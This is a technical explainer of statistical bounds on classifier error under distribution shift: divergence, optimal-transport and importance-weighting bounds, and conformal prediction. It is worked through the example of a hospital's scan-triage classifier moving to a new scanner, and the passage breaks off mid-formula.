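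Alignment causes a further problem if the classes change in frequency. With perfectly aligned features, any classifier flags the same share of old and new scans. If 20% of old scans and 40% of new ones are urgent, that share must be off by at least 20 points in total, and each point is an error. A classifier with no mistakes on the old scans is therefore wrong on at least 20% of the new ones. Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound that also covers partly aligned features:

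source error + target error ≥ ½ × (label distance − feature distance)²

Both distances are Jensen–Shannon distances, which range from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The formula applies when the label distance is at least as large as the feature distance. For the change from 20% to 40% with aligned features, it gives only 1.7%, well below the result of the direct count. It gives 0 when the class frequencies are equal, as in the two-range example, even though the errors there add up to 100%. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) still concludes from it that methods combining invariant features with low source error are "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ.

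Zhao and colleagues also ran domain-adversarial training on four pairs of digit datasets with different class frequencies. Target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. This fits the theorem, although long training can reduce accuracy for other reasons.

The paper offers a bound that replaces λ with the difference between the source and target labelling rules. Under covariate shift that difference is zero. But the lemma behind the bound compares only classifiers within the family, so the labelling rules must also belong to the family. Otherwise the example of odd and even points, where covariate shift holds and the inputs look similar, would contradict the bound. Unlabelled data are again not enough to determine whether a family contains the true labelling rule.

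Reweighting the source cases has a similar drawback. Mansour and colleagues choose weights that minimize the discrepancy, but Stavropoulos points out that this can increase λ by an arbitrary amount. Reweighting also cannot make up for cases missing from the source data. If two classifiers in H disagree only on a region that contains 10% of the new scans and none of the old ones, the discrepancy is at least 10 points whatever the weights.

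### f-divergences and shared projections

Wang and Mao (2024), in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, replace the gap between disagreement rates with an f-divergence, a class of measures that includes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They keep the deployed classifier fixed and maximise over its partner, a refinement that critic-based bounds also use. The KL version is

target error ≤ source error + √(2 × KL discrepancy) + λ

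Suppose the partner with the largest KL discrepancy disagrees with the triage classifier on 2% of old scans and 10% of new ones. The discrepancy is 0.084, so the square-root term adds 41 points to the bound, whereas the plain gap is 8 points. By Pinsker's inequality, the square-root term is never smaller than the largest plain gap. The KL version therefore doesn't improve the bound on a fixed classifier's error rate. It has been more useful in training, where methods based on the new measures outperformed an earlier f-divergence method on three benchmarks.

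Wang and Mao also derive a version that avoids the square root by considering only partners with low source error. If the cut-off is too strict, it excludes g, and the joint error in the bound rises. They keep λ in their bounds but note that they could replace it with either the source labelling rule's error on the target or the target labelling rule's error on the source, whichever is smaller. That term also depends on the target labels.

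Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, observe that discrepancy bounds rarely guarantee high target accuracy. They instead assume more structure, namely that an unknown projection of the features links source and target. A learner can then reach high accuracy with far fewer target samples, but the result does not bound the error of a classifier already in use.

### Algorithms that accept or decline

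The learning programs described earlier, which may reject a task that they cannot certify, belong to a framework called testable learning with distribution shift. Under the standard definition, the guarantee after acceptance is

target error ≤ λ + lowest source error in H + ε

where ε is a small tolerance. If nothing has shifted and the best classifier in H has an error of 8%, λ is 16% and the guarantee is 24% + ε. Ordinary learning would give 8% + ε.

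Stavropoulos removes the middle term with a new quantity, the shift multiaccuracy error:

the maximum over f in H of [ dis_T(h, f) − source error(f) ]

It involves no target labels. If it is at most ε, then h and g disagree on at most source error(g) + ε of target inputs. Adding g's target error, as in line 1 of the proof above, gives

target error ≤ λ + ε

or 16% + ε in the example. This argument works for any classifier, including one that is already deployed, and the resulting bound is never higher than the one from 2009. Computing it still requires a maximum over H, however, so an incomplete search again gives too low a value.

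For some families, an algorithm can bound the discrepancy without searching for the worst classifier. It multiplies the classifier's output by various products of the input features, averages each result over the source and target data, and rejects if any average differs too much between the two. This works if low-degree polynomials can closely bound every classifier in H from above and below under the source distribution. If the algorithm accepts, it gives an upper bound on the divergence term, which the proxy distance cannot provide.

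The known methods assume convenient source distributions, such as a Gaussian, and they are slow. For classifiers with a flat boundary in d Gaussian features, the known method takes time roughly d^(1/ε²), where ε is the tolerance. Stavropoulos proves that under the new definition, any algorithm that uses the data only through approximate averages needs time at least about d^(1/ε). With 100 features and a tolerance of 10 percentage points, this lower bound is 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, steps, ignoring constants.

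## Optimal-transport bounds and the Lipschitz condition

The divergence can be large even if the new scanner only adds a faint noise pattern to every image. Optimal-transport bounds depend instead on how far the inputs have moved, so such a pattern adds little to the bound. But these bounds require a Lipschitz condition, which limits how quickly the classifier's loss can change between nearby inputs.

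### From distance to bound

The Wasserstein-1 distance, W₁, is the least average distance that source inputs have to move to become target inputs. Suppose that half the old scans have a brightness of 0.2 and half 0.6, while half the new ones have 0.3 and half 0.7. Raising the brightness of every old scan by 0.1 turns one population into the other. Moving the scans at 0.2 to 0.7 and those at 0.6 to 0.3 also works, but the average distance is then 0.40. No other way of moving the scans has an average distance below 0.10, so W₁ is 0.10.

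A function is L-Lipschitz if its value changes by at most L per unit of distance. Let loss(x) be the classifier's average loss on input x, and suppose that this function is L-Lipschitz and the same in both populations. If a plan moves x to x′, then

loss(x′) ≤ loss(x) + L × distance(x, x′)

Averaging over the cheapest plan gives

target loss ≤ source loss + L × W₁

By duality, W₁ is also the largest possible difference between a 1-Lipschitz function's target and source averages. Therefore, if the only constraint on the loss is that it is L-Lipschitz, no tighter bound can be derived from L, W₁ and the source loss alone.

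Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, apply this to classifiers that give a score between 0 and 1. Their loss is the absolute difference between the score and the label. If every score in the family H is K-Lipschitz, the difference between any two scores changes by at most 2K per unit of distance. The disagreement between the deployed classifier and the one with the smallest joint error can therefore grow by at most 2K × W₁. Putting that in place of half the divergence in the earlier proof gives

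target error ≤ source error + 2K × W₁ + λ

For the triage classifier, suppose that W₁ is 0.10, K is 1 and the average difference between score and label on old scans is 0.08. The bound is 0.08 + 0.20 + λ, or 28% plus λ. The hospital has 5.27 percentage points left after the Hoeffding limit, so even with λ = 0, W₁ would have to be below 0.027.

A smaller K shrinks the transport term but can increase λ. For example, if two scans lie 0.2 apart and have opposite labels, a score with K = 1 can differ by at most 0.2 between them, so its losses on them sum to at least 0.8. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* describes an earlier Wasserstein bound by Redko and colleagues, which instead requires the classifiers to come from the unit ball of a kernel space.

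Shen and colleagues used their theorem to motivate a training method that brings source and target features closer together. On 12 pairs of Amazon product categories, the method averaged 82.4% accuracy on target data, compared with 77.8% for training on source data alone and 80.7% for domain-adversarial training.

### When labels change abruptly

The loss at an input depends on its true label as well as on the score, so the labels also have to vary smoothly. A rule that labels every nodule above 6 mm urgent violates this condition, because the label jumps at 6 mm. The bound of Shen and colleagues includes the error from such jumps in λ.

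Courty, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *Joint distribution optimal transportation for domain adaptation*, allow a limited number of jumps. Their transport plan pairs old scans and their true labels with new scans and the classifier's predictions, which stand in for the missing labels. Each pair costs

α × distance between the scans + loss between the old label and the new prediction

Let W be the average cost of the cheapest plan, and let g be a smooth classifier with a small joint error. The proof compares the deployed classifier h with g:

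1. The loss of h on a new scan is at most the loss of g on that scan plus the gap between their answers.
2. That gap is at most the gap between h's answer and the paired old label, plus g's loss on the old scan, plus the change in g's answer between the two scans.
3. The change in g's answer is at most s per unit of distance, except in a share φ(s) of pairs.

Courty and colleagues call the third condition probabilistic transfer Lipschitzness. (They write λ for the slope s, which has nothing to do with the joint error.) With α = k × s, the three lines give

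target error ≤ W + joint error of g + k × M × φ(s) + sampling term

Here k is the maximum slope of the loss itself, and M is the largest difference between two of g's outputs. With the absolute loss and scores between 0 and 1, both are at most 1.

Suppose that the paired scans are 0.10 apart on average, s is 1, and 9% of new scans receive a prediction that differs from the paired old label. W is then 19%. A joint error of 7% and a φ of 5% bring the bound to 31%. The sampling term is

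√( 2 ln(2/δ) / c′ ) × ( 1/√5,000 + 1/√2,000 )

where c′ is a constant that depends on the data distribution. If c′ were 1, the term would add another 10 points.

The source error of h doesn't appear in this bound, because the comparison with old labels takes its place. But g's joint error depends on target labels, and so does φ, since g itself does. Unlabelled data alone therefore cannot give the bound a value. (Confidence optimal transport, which also transports predictions, gives an estimate instead.)

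*Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein Distances* (2017) gives a bound that contains only a transport distance and a sampling term, with no joint error. The bound limits how far a classifier trained by the paper's method falls short of the best possible one, so it doesn't apply to a classifier already in use.

### Mistakes are not smooth

The hospital's 15% limit applies to the share of wrong decisions, which no Lipschitz constant can control directly. If all old scans lie 0.01 below the decision cut-off and all new ones 0.01 above it, W₁ is only 0.02, but the error may have risen from 0% to 100%.

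One remedy is to bound the share of mistakes by twice the average absolute loss. This works because a wrong decision at a cut-off of 0.5 means the score is at least 0.5 away from the label. The bound of 28% plus λ on the loss then becomes a bound of 56% plus 2λ on the share of mistakes.

Another option is a margin loss, which counts every mistake as 1 and every correct answer whose score is at least m beyond the cut-off as 0, and falls linearly in between. It is never lower than the mistake count, and for a fixed label it changes by at most K/m per unit of distance. With K = 1 and m = 0.2, moving the scans by 0.10 can add 50 percentage points, even if every scan keeps its label. A wider margin reduces this term, but then more correct answers on the old scans count as partly wrong.

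### The constant and the units

A distance W₁ of 0.10 can't be interpreted without the classifier's Lipschitz constant K, because the bound depends on their product. Multiplying every feature by 10 and dividing the classifier's weights by 10 leaves its predictions the same. W₁ rises from 0.10 to 1.0, K falls from 1 to 0.1, and the product stays at 0.10. Stretching only a feature that the classifier ignores, such as a printed stamp, can increase W₁ without reducing K, which loosens the bound.

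For a neural network, a simple upper limit on K is the product of the upper limits for its layers. Ten layers that can each double a distance give 2¹⁰ = 1,024, although the network's real constant may be much smaller. Shen and colleagues argue that regularisation usually keeps K from becoming too large, but computing the bound requires a numerical value for K. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues object in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) that the constant becomes extremely large for deep networks.

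Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, work around this by measuring the shift in a network's internal features and bounding only the last layer. For logistic regression, K is a quarter of the length of the weight vector. For a linear classifier with several classes, it is half the largest distance between two classes' weight vectors, if output differences are summed across classes. Both values of K are easy to compute, but the bound now requires the true labels to vary smoothly with the features. If the network has discarded the detail that makes a scan urgent, two scans with the same features can have different labels.

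### Estimating the distance

The dual definition allows the distance to be estimated by training a network to maximise the gap between its average outputs on source and target data, as Shen and colleagues do. If the search is incomplete, the estimate is too small, as with the proxy distance in the previous section. But their training only penalises violations of the 1-Lipschitz limit and doesn't rule them out, so the estimate can also be too large.

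The plug-in estimate uses the optimal transport plan between the two samples. It tends to be too high, which is safer for an upper bound but can make the bound useless. Chen and Xia note that with d features and sample size N, this excess shrinks roughly as N^(−1/d), so when d is 20, halving it takes about a million times as much data. They also use a standard convergence theorem that gives an error limit that improves quickly as N grows, but for an error of 0.1 with 20 features, the theorem applies only once N exceeds 10²² times a constant.

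Chen and Xia reduce the excess by splitting each sample in half. They compute distances between old and new halves, and also between the two halves from the same scanner, which would be zero without sampling variation. The estimate is the square root of

average squared distance between scanners − average squared distance within scanners

where the absolute value guards against a negative result. If the distance is 0.26 between scanners and 0.24 within each of them, the corrected estimate is √(0.0676 − 0.0576) = 0.10. With K = 1, the uncorrected distance would have added 52 points to the bound of Shen and colleagues instead of 20.

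The correction also means that the estimate no longer reliably errs high, which had made it safe to use in an upper bound. Chen and Xia prove that their corrected estimate converges to the true distance, but only for samples above a size that the theorem does not specify. A hospital with 2,000 scans therefore cannot use the theorem to set an upper limit on the distance.

### Chen and Xia's concept-shift term

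Zhao and colleagues replace λ with the difference between the source and target labelling rules. Without overlap, this difference has no definite value, because the source population doesn't determine a label for inputs that never occur in it. Chen and Xia instead compare the label distribution at each target input with that at its paired source input.

They choose the pairs by entropic optimal transport. This adds a penalty, with weight β, for plans that depart from random pairing. A positive β makes the best plan unique and speeds up the calculation, but also raises the measured distance slightly. For the absolute loss and a K-Lipschitz score, their bound is

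target error ≤ source error + K × transport cost + concept term

With the hospital's numbers and β close to zero, the bound is 0.08 + 0.10, or 18%, plus the concept term. If both populations share a labelling rule and that rule is also K-Lipschitz, the concept term is at most K × W₁, which is another 0.10. The total bound is then 28% again, this time without λ.

However, estimating the concept term requires target labels. The estimator measures how much the observed labels in each pair differ and averages the differences, weighted by the transport plan. DataShifts, the algorithm that computes the whole bound, takes labelled samples from both populations. In an earlier version of the paper, *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2025) also describe DataShifts as a tool for labelled data. By "estimable" they mean that labelled samples are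 enough to estimate the bound, not that it can be estimated without labels.

A hospital with 2,000 labelled new scans could count the classifier's mistakes directly, with a Hoeffding margin of 2.7 points, without needing a Lipschitz constant. DataShifts is more useful for explaining why the error changed, since it separates movement of the inputs from differences in the labels. Without target labels, the hospital would have to assume a limit on the concept term. If it assumed 6%, the bound would be 24%.

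Noisy labels inflate the concept estimate. Suppose the old and new readers each have a 10% chance of labeling any scan "urgent". The true concept term is zero, but two independent labels differ 18% of the time, so the estimate is 18%. In Chen and Xia's simulations, the estimate exceeded the true term of 1.0 by 0.14 at a noise level of 0.5 and by 1.45 at a noise level of 2.

They tested DataShifts on three real or semi-artificial tasks, using the target labels each time:

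| Task | Data | What the classifier or predictor saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme stability | 60 enzyme families as source, 120 as separate targets | 20 measured features | the bounds mostly lay just above the actual errors, with a large concept term |
| ColoredMNIST | 70,000 handwritten digits with colour shifts | 128 internal features | the bound followed the test error closely during training |
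| PACS | 9,991 images in different artistic styles | 2,048 internal features | the bound was looser but showed the same trend within each training run |

The enzyme task predicts a temperature, so it isn't evidence about classification. ColoredMNIST and PACS are classification tasks, but Chen and Xia measured error on them with the absolute loss, not the share of misclassified examples. A bound that rises and falls with the error during training can help compare versions of a model, but the hospital also needs the bound to be low enough to be useful.

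One ColoredMNIST target reverses the usual link between colour and label, and the concept estimate there was between 1.45 and 1.49, depending on β. If the label distance adds up the differences across both classes, two different labels are 2 apart, so over 70% of the paired images had different labels.

### Certificates for noisy classifiers

Adding random noise to each input before classification makes a Lipschitz constant for the original network unnecessary. If two scans are close together, their noisy versions overlap, so the classifier has similar chances of being right on both. Kumar and colleagues average this over a transport plan and prove that the noisy classifier's accuracy changes by at most ψ(ε), where ε is an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ,

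ψ(ε) = erf( ε / (2√2 σ) )

where erf is the error function found in statistical software. The result applies directly to mistakes, without a margin or a substitute loss. With ε = 0.10 and σ = 1, it adds 3.99 points. If the noisy classifier still makes 400 mistakes on the 5,000 old scans, the exact source limit is 8.66% and the bound is 12.65%, which is below the hospital's limit. But noise often costs accuracy. If the classifier makes 600 mistakes, the bound is about 16.8%. The hospital would also have to use the noisy classifier for its patients, since the bound does not apply to the original one.

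Kumar and colleagues tested the method on small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. One version, which randomly keeps a single colour channel, had a certified accuracy of 87.1% for colour shifts of any size. Noise that covers every hue rotation also gave a certificate that didn't depend on the size of the hue shift.

The certificate requires each case to keep its label as its image changes. Kumar and colleagues call this covariate shift, but it differs from the covariate shift defined earlier, in which a given image keeps the same risk. Their version suits a scanner change in which the same anatomy produces a different image. It also requires the class frequencies to stay the same. If urgent cases rise from 20% to 40%, the distance is infinite, because some routine cases would have to become urgent and labels are not allowed to change.

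The user has to supply the radius ε. Computing it from unlabelled scans could give too small a value, because the transport plan with the smallest average distance might pair an urgent old scan with a routine new one. Scanning some patients on both machines would be better, since each patient's two images have the same true label. The average distance between these paired images is an upper limit on W₁ for that group, apart from sampling error. The colour and brightness certificates treat two images as infinitely far apart unless one is an exact transformation of the other, so real pairs of scans would probably need a distance between pixels instead.

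*Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) drops the Lipschitz condition and requires only a bounded loss. It finds the worst average loss within a chosen Hellinger distance r of the source distribution. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that have nothing in common. For a simple count of mistakes with source error e, the worst case is

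sin²( arcsin √e + arccos(1 − r²) )

until it reaches 100%. A source error of 8% can thus become 17.2% at a distance of 0.10. Known structure can give a tighter limit. If urgent cases rise from 20% to 40% and nothing else changes, the Hellinger distance is 0.156 and the worst case is about 24%. But under label shift no class has become more than twice as common, so the error can at most double, to 16%.

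Here, too, the user has to choose the radius, and it must cover changes in both the images and the labels. The distance between the old and new images equals the distance with labels included if covariate shift holds, but otherwise it can be too small. If every new image has a recognisable noise pattern that the old ones lack, the distance is 1 and the certificate is vacuous.

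## Reweighting labelled source data under covariate shift

If covariate shift and overlap hold, the labelled old scans and the new mix of scans together determine the target error, so the hospital doesn't have to assume a joint error or choose a radius. It only has to weight each old scan by how much more or less common its kind has become. The earlier bound of 17.3% relied on knowing that no kind of scan had become more than twice as common. Using these weights can bring the bound below 15%.

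### The identity

Let S(x) and T(x) be the shares of input x in the source and the target, and let e(x) be the probability that the classifier is wrong on x. Under covariate shift, e(x) is the same in both populations. The importance weight w(x) = T(x)/S(x) is how many times more common x is in the target, so

target error = Σ T(x) e(x) = Σ S(x) w(x) e(x)

The last sum is the source average of mistakes, each multiplied by its weight. Overlap guarantees that S(x) is never zero where T(x) is positive.

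Suppose that scans are either clear or grainy. Of the 5,000 labelled old scans, 4,000 are clear and the triage classifier gets 200 of them wrong. The other 1,000 are grainy, and it gets 200 of those wrong too. On the new scanner, 40% of scans are grainy instead of 20%. A grainy scan then has a weight of 40/20 = 2 and a clear one has 60/80 = 0.75, so the weighted error is

(0.75 × 200 + 2 × 200) / 5,000 = 11%

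This matches the direct calculation, 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20%.

### From a domain classifier to a weighted error

Real scans vary too much to sort into two kinds, so the hospital has to estimate a weight for each one. It can do this with a domain classifier that outputs a probability g(x) that a scan x is new.

1. Train the domain classifier on scans that will not enter the error calculation. The hospital could use its 2,000 new scans and 4,000 old ones from the set on which it trained the triage classifier, since this step needs no labels. As Pournaderi (2026) notes in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, this leaves the whole labelled hold-out sample for the bound. (The triage classifier's internal features may look different on its own training scans, so the domain classifier should work from the images.)
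2. Turn the probabilities into weights. By Bayes' rule, w(x) = g(x)/(1 − g(x)) × (old training scans / new training scans). A grainy scan has g = 0.5, which gives 1 × 2 = 2.
3. Check that the weights average about 1 on the 5,000 labelled scans. In the example, chance alone would rarely move the average by more than 0.015.
4. Compute the weighted error.
5. Add a sampling term that allows for the largest weight or for the variance of the weighted mistakes.

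The third step extends to anything the hospital can observe on both scanners. Shalizi's *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) derive the identity for any function of the input, not just the error. The weighted share of old scans that the classifier flags as urgent should therefore match the unweighted share of new scans it flags. If the two shares differ by more than chance would explain, the weights are wrong or overlap fails. A match does not confirm covariate shift.

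### How a few scans can carry the answer

Suppose instead that 0.1% of old scans have a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 0.90. The heavy scans stand for 0.1% × 100 = 10% of the target, but the hospital has only five of them. A common warning sign is the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

If the weights average 1, the effective sample size equals the number of cases divided by the mean squared weight. For the grainy scans, the mean squared weight is 1.25, which gives an effective sample size of 4,000. With the five heavily weighted scans, the mean squared weight is 10.8 and the effective sample size falls to about 460.

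Even an effective sample size of 460 overstates the evidence about the five heavy scans, which carry a tenth of the total weight. One mistake among them adds 2 percentage points to the weighted error. If the classifier's true error on such scans is 30%, it has a 17% chance of getting all five right, and the weighted error would then omit the 3 points they should contribute. The number of heavy scans also varies by chance, and another sample of 5,000 would contain two or fewer about 12% of the time. If it contained none, the effective sample size would be close to 5,000, and the only sign of a problem would be an average weight of 0.90.

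The effective sample size can also be misleading because it doesn't account for where the mistakes fall. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that may leave some cases unanswered. In one family of simulations, the number of labels needed for a guarantee had almost no correlation with the overall effective sample size (0.03) but a strong correlation with a similar measure restricted to the answered cases (0.94).

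### Bounds for a weighted average

If the hospital knows the exact weights and none exceeds B, a weighted mistake lies between 0 and B, so Hoeffding's margin is B times as wide as for a plain error rate.

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, replace most of this dependence on B with the mean squared weight, d₂. Its logarithm is the second-order Rényi divergence between target and source, and d₂ is 1 when nothing has shifted. With probability at least 1 − δ,

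target error ≤ weighted error + 2B ln(1/δ) / (3m) + √( 2 d₂ ln(1/δ) / m )

An empirical Bernstein limit, which Pournaderi uses in a comparison of methods, depends on the measured standard deviation s of the weighted mistakes:

target error ≤ weighted error + s √( 2 ln(2/δ) / m ) + 7B ln(2/δ) / (3(m − 1))

A fourth option is rejection sampling, which Park and colleagues (2021) use in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* to calibrate prediction sets. The hospital keeps each old scan with probability w(x)/B. The kept scans have the same distribution as the new ones, so the hospital can apply the exact binomial limit to them.

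The table gives the results for δ = 0.05. In the last column, the classifier gets all five heavy scans right and 400 others wrong, for a weighted error of 7.2%.

| Method | Grainy scans, largest weight 2 | Five heavy scans, largest weight 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 14.46% | vacuous |
| Rényi divergence | 14.95% | 22.6% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 12.93% | 25.4% |
| Rejection sampling | about 12.1% | 14.8% with 3 mistakes among 50 kept scans, 17.4% with 4 |

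For the grainy scans, the Rényi bound is slightly looser than Hoeffding's because its variance term allows for a classifier that is wrong on every case. The empirical Bernstein bound uses the sample variance, which is smaller because mistakes are fairly rare.

Rejection sampling does well here, but its result depends on a random draw. With the heavy scans it keeps about 50 of the 5,000, and one more mistake among those 50 moves the bound from just below the hospital's 15% limit to well above it. Repeating the draw and reporting the best result would invalidate the guarantee. In Pournaderi's simulations, which concern prediction sets, rejection sampling gave the tightest valid results under smooth shifts. Methods that use every case did better in seven of eight settings with 20,000 labelled cases where the largest weights fell on a small part of the target.

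These bounds can be much tighter than those based on a divergence. A domain classifier that was right about 90% of scans from each scanner gave a divergence bound of 88% plus λ. If the domain classifier distinguishes only two kinds of scan, the weights are 9 and 0.11. If the triage classifier is also wrong on 8% of each kind, the empirical Bernstein limit is 12.6%. The divergence bound is looser because it has to allow for mistakes concentrated on the scans that look new, but the hospital can count the mistakes on its 500 labelled scans of that kind.

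B has to cover the weight of every possible input, so the largest weight in the sample may be smaller than B. For many distributions the weights are unbounded and no finite B exists. In Shalizi's example, the mean of a bell curve moves by a twentieth of its standard deviation, and the weights grow without limit in the tail even though d₂ is only about 1.0025. Cortes and colleagues prove a bound that needs only a finite d₂, but its sampling term shrinks more slowly, in proportion to m^(−3/8). With 5,000 cases, that term adds about 27 percentage points to the bound even if nothing has shifted and the family of classifiers is about as simple as possible.

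If the target is much more spread out than the source, d₂ itself can be infinite. For bell curves, this happens when the ratio of the source's standard deviation to the target's is 0.71 or less. Cortes and colleagues trained classifiers with exact weights on such data. At a ratio of 0.3, the error was still close to 50% after 5,000 training cases, while at 0.75 training succeeded fairly quickly.

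### Errors in the weights and missing overlap

A weighted error can be wrong for three separate reasons, and more labelled old scans reliably reduce only the first.

| Error | How it shows | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | a few extreme weights, a small effective sample size | more labelled old scans |
| Error in the weights | a poorly calibrated domain classifier, or weighted old scans that don't match the new ones | more unlabelled scans, or a better model of the weights |
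| Missing overlap | new scans with no similar old scan, or an average weight well below 1 | labels for the unfamiliar new scans |

A domain classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies, so that 30% of the scans it gives a 30% probability of being new are new. Small calibration errors change the weights most when the probability is near 100%. With twice as many old training scans as new ones, a probability of 98% gives a weight of 98, while 99% gives a weight of 198.

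If both the true and the estimated weights average 1, the resulting bias in the weighted error is at most half the average absolute error of the weights. Suppose the hospital estimates 1.75 instead of 2 for grainy scans and 0.8125 instead of 0.75 for clear ones. The bias could then be as large as 5 percentage points, but it is only 0.75 points, because the weighted error is 10.25% instead of 11%. Errors in the weights bias the weighted error only to the extent that they are correlated with the classifier's mistakes. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) calls the features associated with those mistakes "prediction error modifiers".

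Pournaderi found the same pattern in a simulation with five features. With weights from logistic regression, the worst-case bias was 2 to 6 points and the actual bias was at most 0.5. But logistic regression had the right form for that shift, which a hospital could not assume. A more flexible kernel method also had a small actual bias, but its largest weight was 36 when the true value was about 4, which made the sampling term too large for a useful guarantee. The hospital could compute neither bias, since the same data are compatible with more than one set of true weights.

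Normalising the weights can accidentally hide missing overlap. If the new scanner leaves a recognisable noise pattern on every image, a good domain classifier gives every old scan a weight close to zero, so the average weight is also close to zero. Many programs then divide the weights by their average, which makes the new average 1 regardless of the data. Cortes and colleagues point out that after this step a single scan can dominate all the others. The hospital should therefore check the average before normalising the weights.

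With exact weights, the expected average weight equals the share of the target that has counterparts in the source. The rest of the target can add at most its own share to the error. If 4% of new scans have no counterparts in the archive, the bound rises by 4 percentage points. Breitholtz and Johansson quote a bound with such a term, which they set to zero because they built their datasets to overlap. They also treated their weights, the largest of which was about 11, as exact.

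### Clipping large weights

Clipping replaces every weight above a chosen limit with that limit. This shrinks the sampling term but leaves part of the target distribution out of the error estimate. The omitted share is the average amount by which the weights exceed the limit. A valid bound has to add this share back because the classifier might be wrong on all of it.

With the five heavy scans, clipping at 10 raises the effective sample size from 460 to about 4,500. But it also removes 0.1% × 90 = 9% of the target distribution. Adding those 9 points to the clipped error of 7.2% gives 16.2%, which exceeds the hospital's limit even without a sampling term.

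Clipping works better when the heavily weighted cases are a small part of the target. In Pournaderi's main example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the source and about 1% of the target, and has a weight of 21. With 5,000 cases, Hoeffding's margin is 36 points. Clipping the weights at 1 reduces the margin to 1.7 points but adds 1 point of bias, for a total of 2.7 points.

The share of weight removed by clipping also has to be estimated. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) describes training a model to predict the clipped weights directly, which avoids estimating weights that may have no upper limit. If overlap holds and the model is accurate, the removed share is 1 minus the average clipped weight on unlabelled source data. Cortes and colleagues expect clipping to help less when the large weights are real than when they come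 from estimation error.

### Doubly robust estimation

The hospital can make the result less sensitive to the weights by also training a model r(x) that predicts the probability of a mistake on each scan. A doubly robust estimate combines the two:

average of r(x) over new scans + average of w(x) × (mistake − r(x)) over old scans

The first part is the model's estimate of the target error, and the second uses labelled cases to correct it. Suppose the model predicts errors of 4% on clear scans and 18% on grainy ones, when the true rates are 5% and 20%. Its estimate for the target is 9.6%. With the inaccurate weights from before, 0.8125 and 1.75, the correction adds 1.35 points, giving 10.95%. This is much closer to the true 11% than the 9.6% from the model alone or the 10.25% from the weights alone.

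The remaining bias is the error in the weights times the error in the model, averaged over the kinds of scan. It is zero if either the weights or the model is right, which *Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research* (2026) also proves for estimated weights. If both are wrong, the estimate can be too high or too low.

Ulichney and Coston adapt this approach to a target with no observed outcomes. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes splitting the data into parts and evaluating each part with models trained on the others, so that all the data is used but no model is applied to its own training data. Confidence limits follow from the estimated variance, but they rely on large samples and sufficiently accurate models, so they lack the finite-sample guarantee of the bounds above.

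### An upper limit with estimated weights

To keep that guarantee, the hospital can replace each weight with an upper limit on it. Mistakes never count negatively, so this can only raise the weighted error. Pournaderi similarly proves that the guarantee for prediction sets remains exact if an interval around each weight contains the true value, although the sets become larger.

Constructing the intervals requires an assumption. Park and colleagues assume that the distributions are smooth, but *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) describes their procedure as a heuristic. Liu and colleagues study a system that must answer a minimum share of cases and keep its error on them below a limit, and they prove that this problem requires some assumption of this kind. If only an upper bound on the weights is known, no method can reliably certify both requirements across all such shifts, however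 large the samples are.

Their own method requires the user to divide the inputs into cells beforehand and assumes that the weight is constant within each cell. In 1,024 simulated settings, it issued no false certificates but certified only 8 settings. A version with the exact weights certified 583. On a real shift between two question-answering datasets, the method certified nothing.

The hospital could use clear and grainy scans as its cells. Grainy scans make up 800 of the 4,000 old scans from step 1 and 800 of the 2,000 new ones. If the hospital reserves half of δ for these counts, exact binomial limits put the weight at no more than 2.32 for a grainy scan and 0.80 for a clear one. Weighting each mistake by its cell's upper limit gives an error of 12.48%. The empirical Bernstein term at the other half of δ adds 2.46 points, for a bound of 14.94%. This is just below the 15% limit, but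 it is valid only if the mix of images within each cell has stayed the same.

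## Prediction sets with estimated weights

The hospital can use the same weights to build prediction sets, which list every plausible label for a scan. A scan's set might be {urgent}, or {urgent, routine} if neither label can be ruled out. The coverage of prediction sets is the share of cases whose set contains the true label, whereas the coverage of a bound is a share of shifts. If the hospital knows that the sets' coverage is at least 95% on the new scanner, it can bound the classifier's error by counting the sets that contain any label other than the classifier's answer.

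### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction turns any fixed classifier into one that outputs sets. With 5,000 labelled old scans and a target coverage of 95%, it works as follows:

1. Give each label a score that is high when the label fits the scan badly, such as 1 minus the classifier's probability for that label.
2. Compute the score of the true label on each of the 5,000 scans and sort the scores.
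3. Take the 4,751st smallest score as the threshold.
4. For a new scan, include every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.80, a label enters the set when the classifier gives it a probability of at least 20%. A scan that the classifier rates 90% urgent gets {urgent}, and one that it rates 60% urgent gets both labels.

If nothing has shifted, the new scan's true score is equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95.0% chance (4,751 in 5,001) of falling at or below the threshold. A poor classifier makes the sets larger but doesn't change this probability.

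### Weighting the old scans

After a shift, the places in the ranking are no longer equally likely. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for this with importance weights. Imagine all 5,001 scans in a pile, without knowing which one is new. Under covariate shift, the chance that a particular scan is the new one is proportional to its weight. The method therefore gives the score of old scan i the share

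w(xᵢ) / ( w(x₁) + … + w(x₅₀₀₀) + w(x) )

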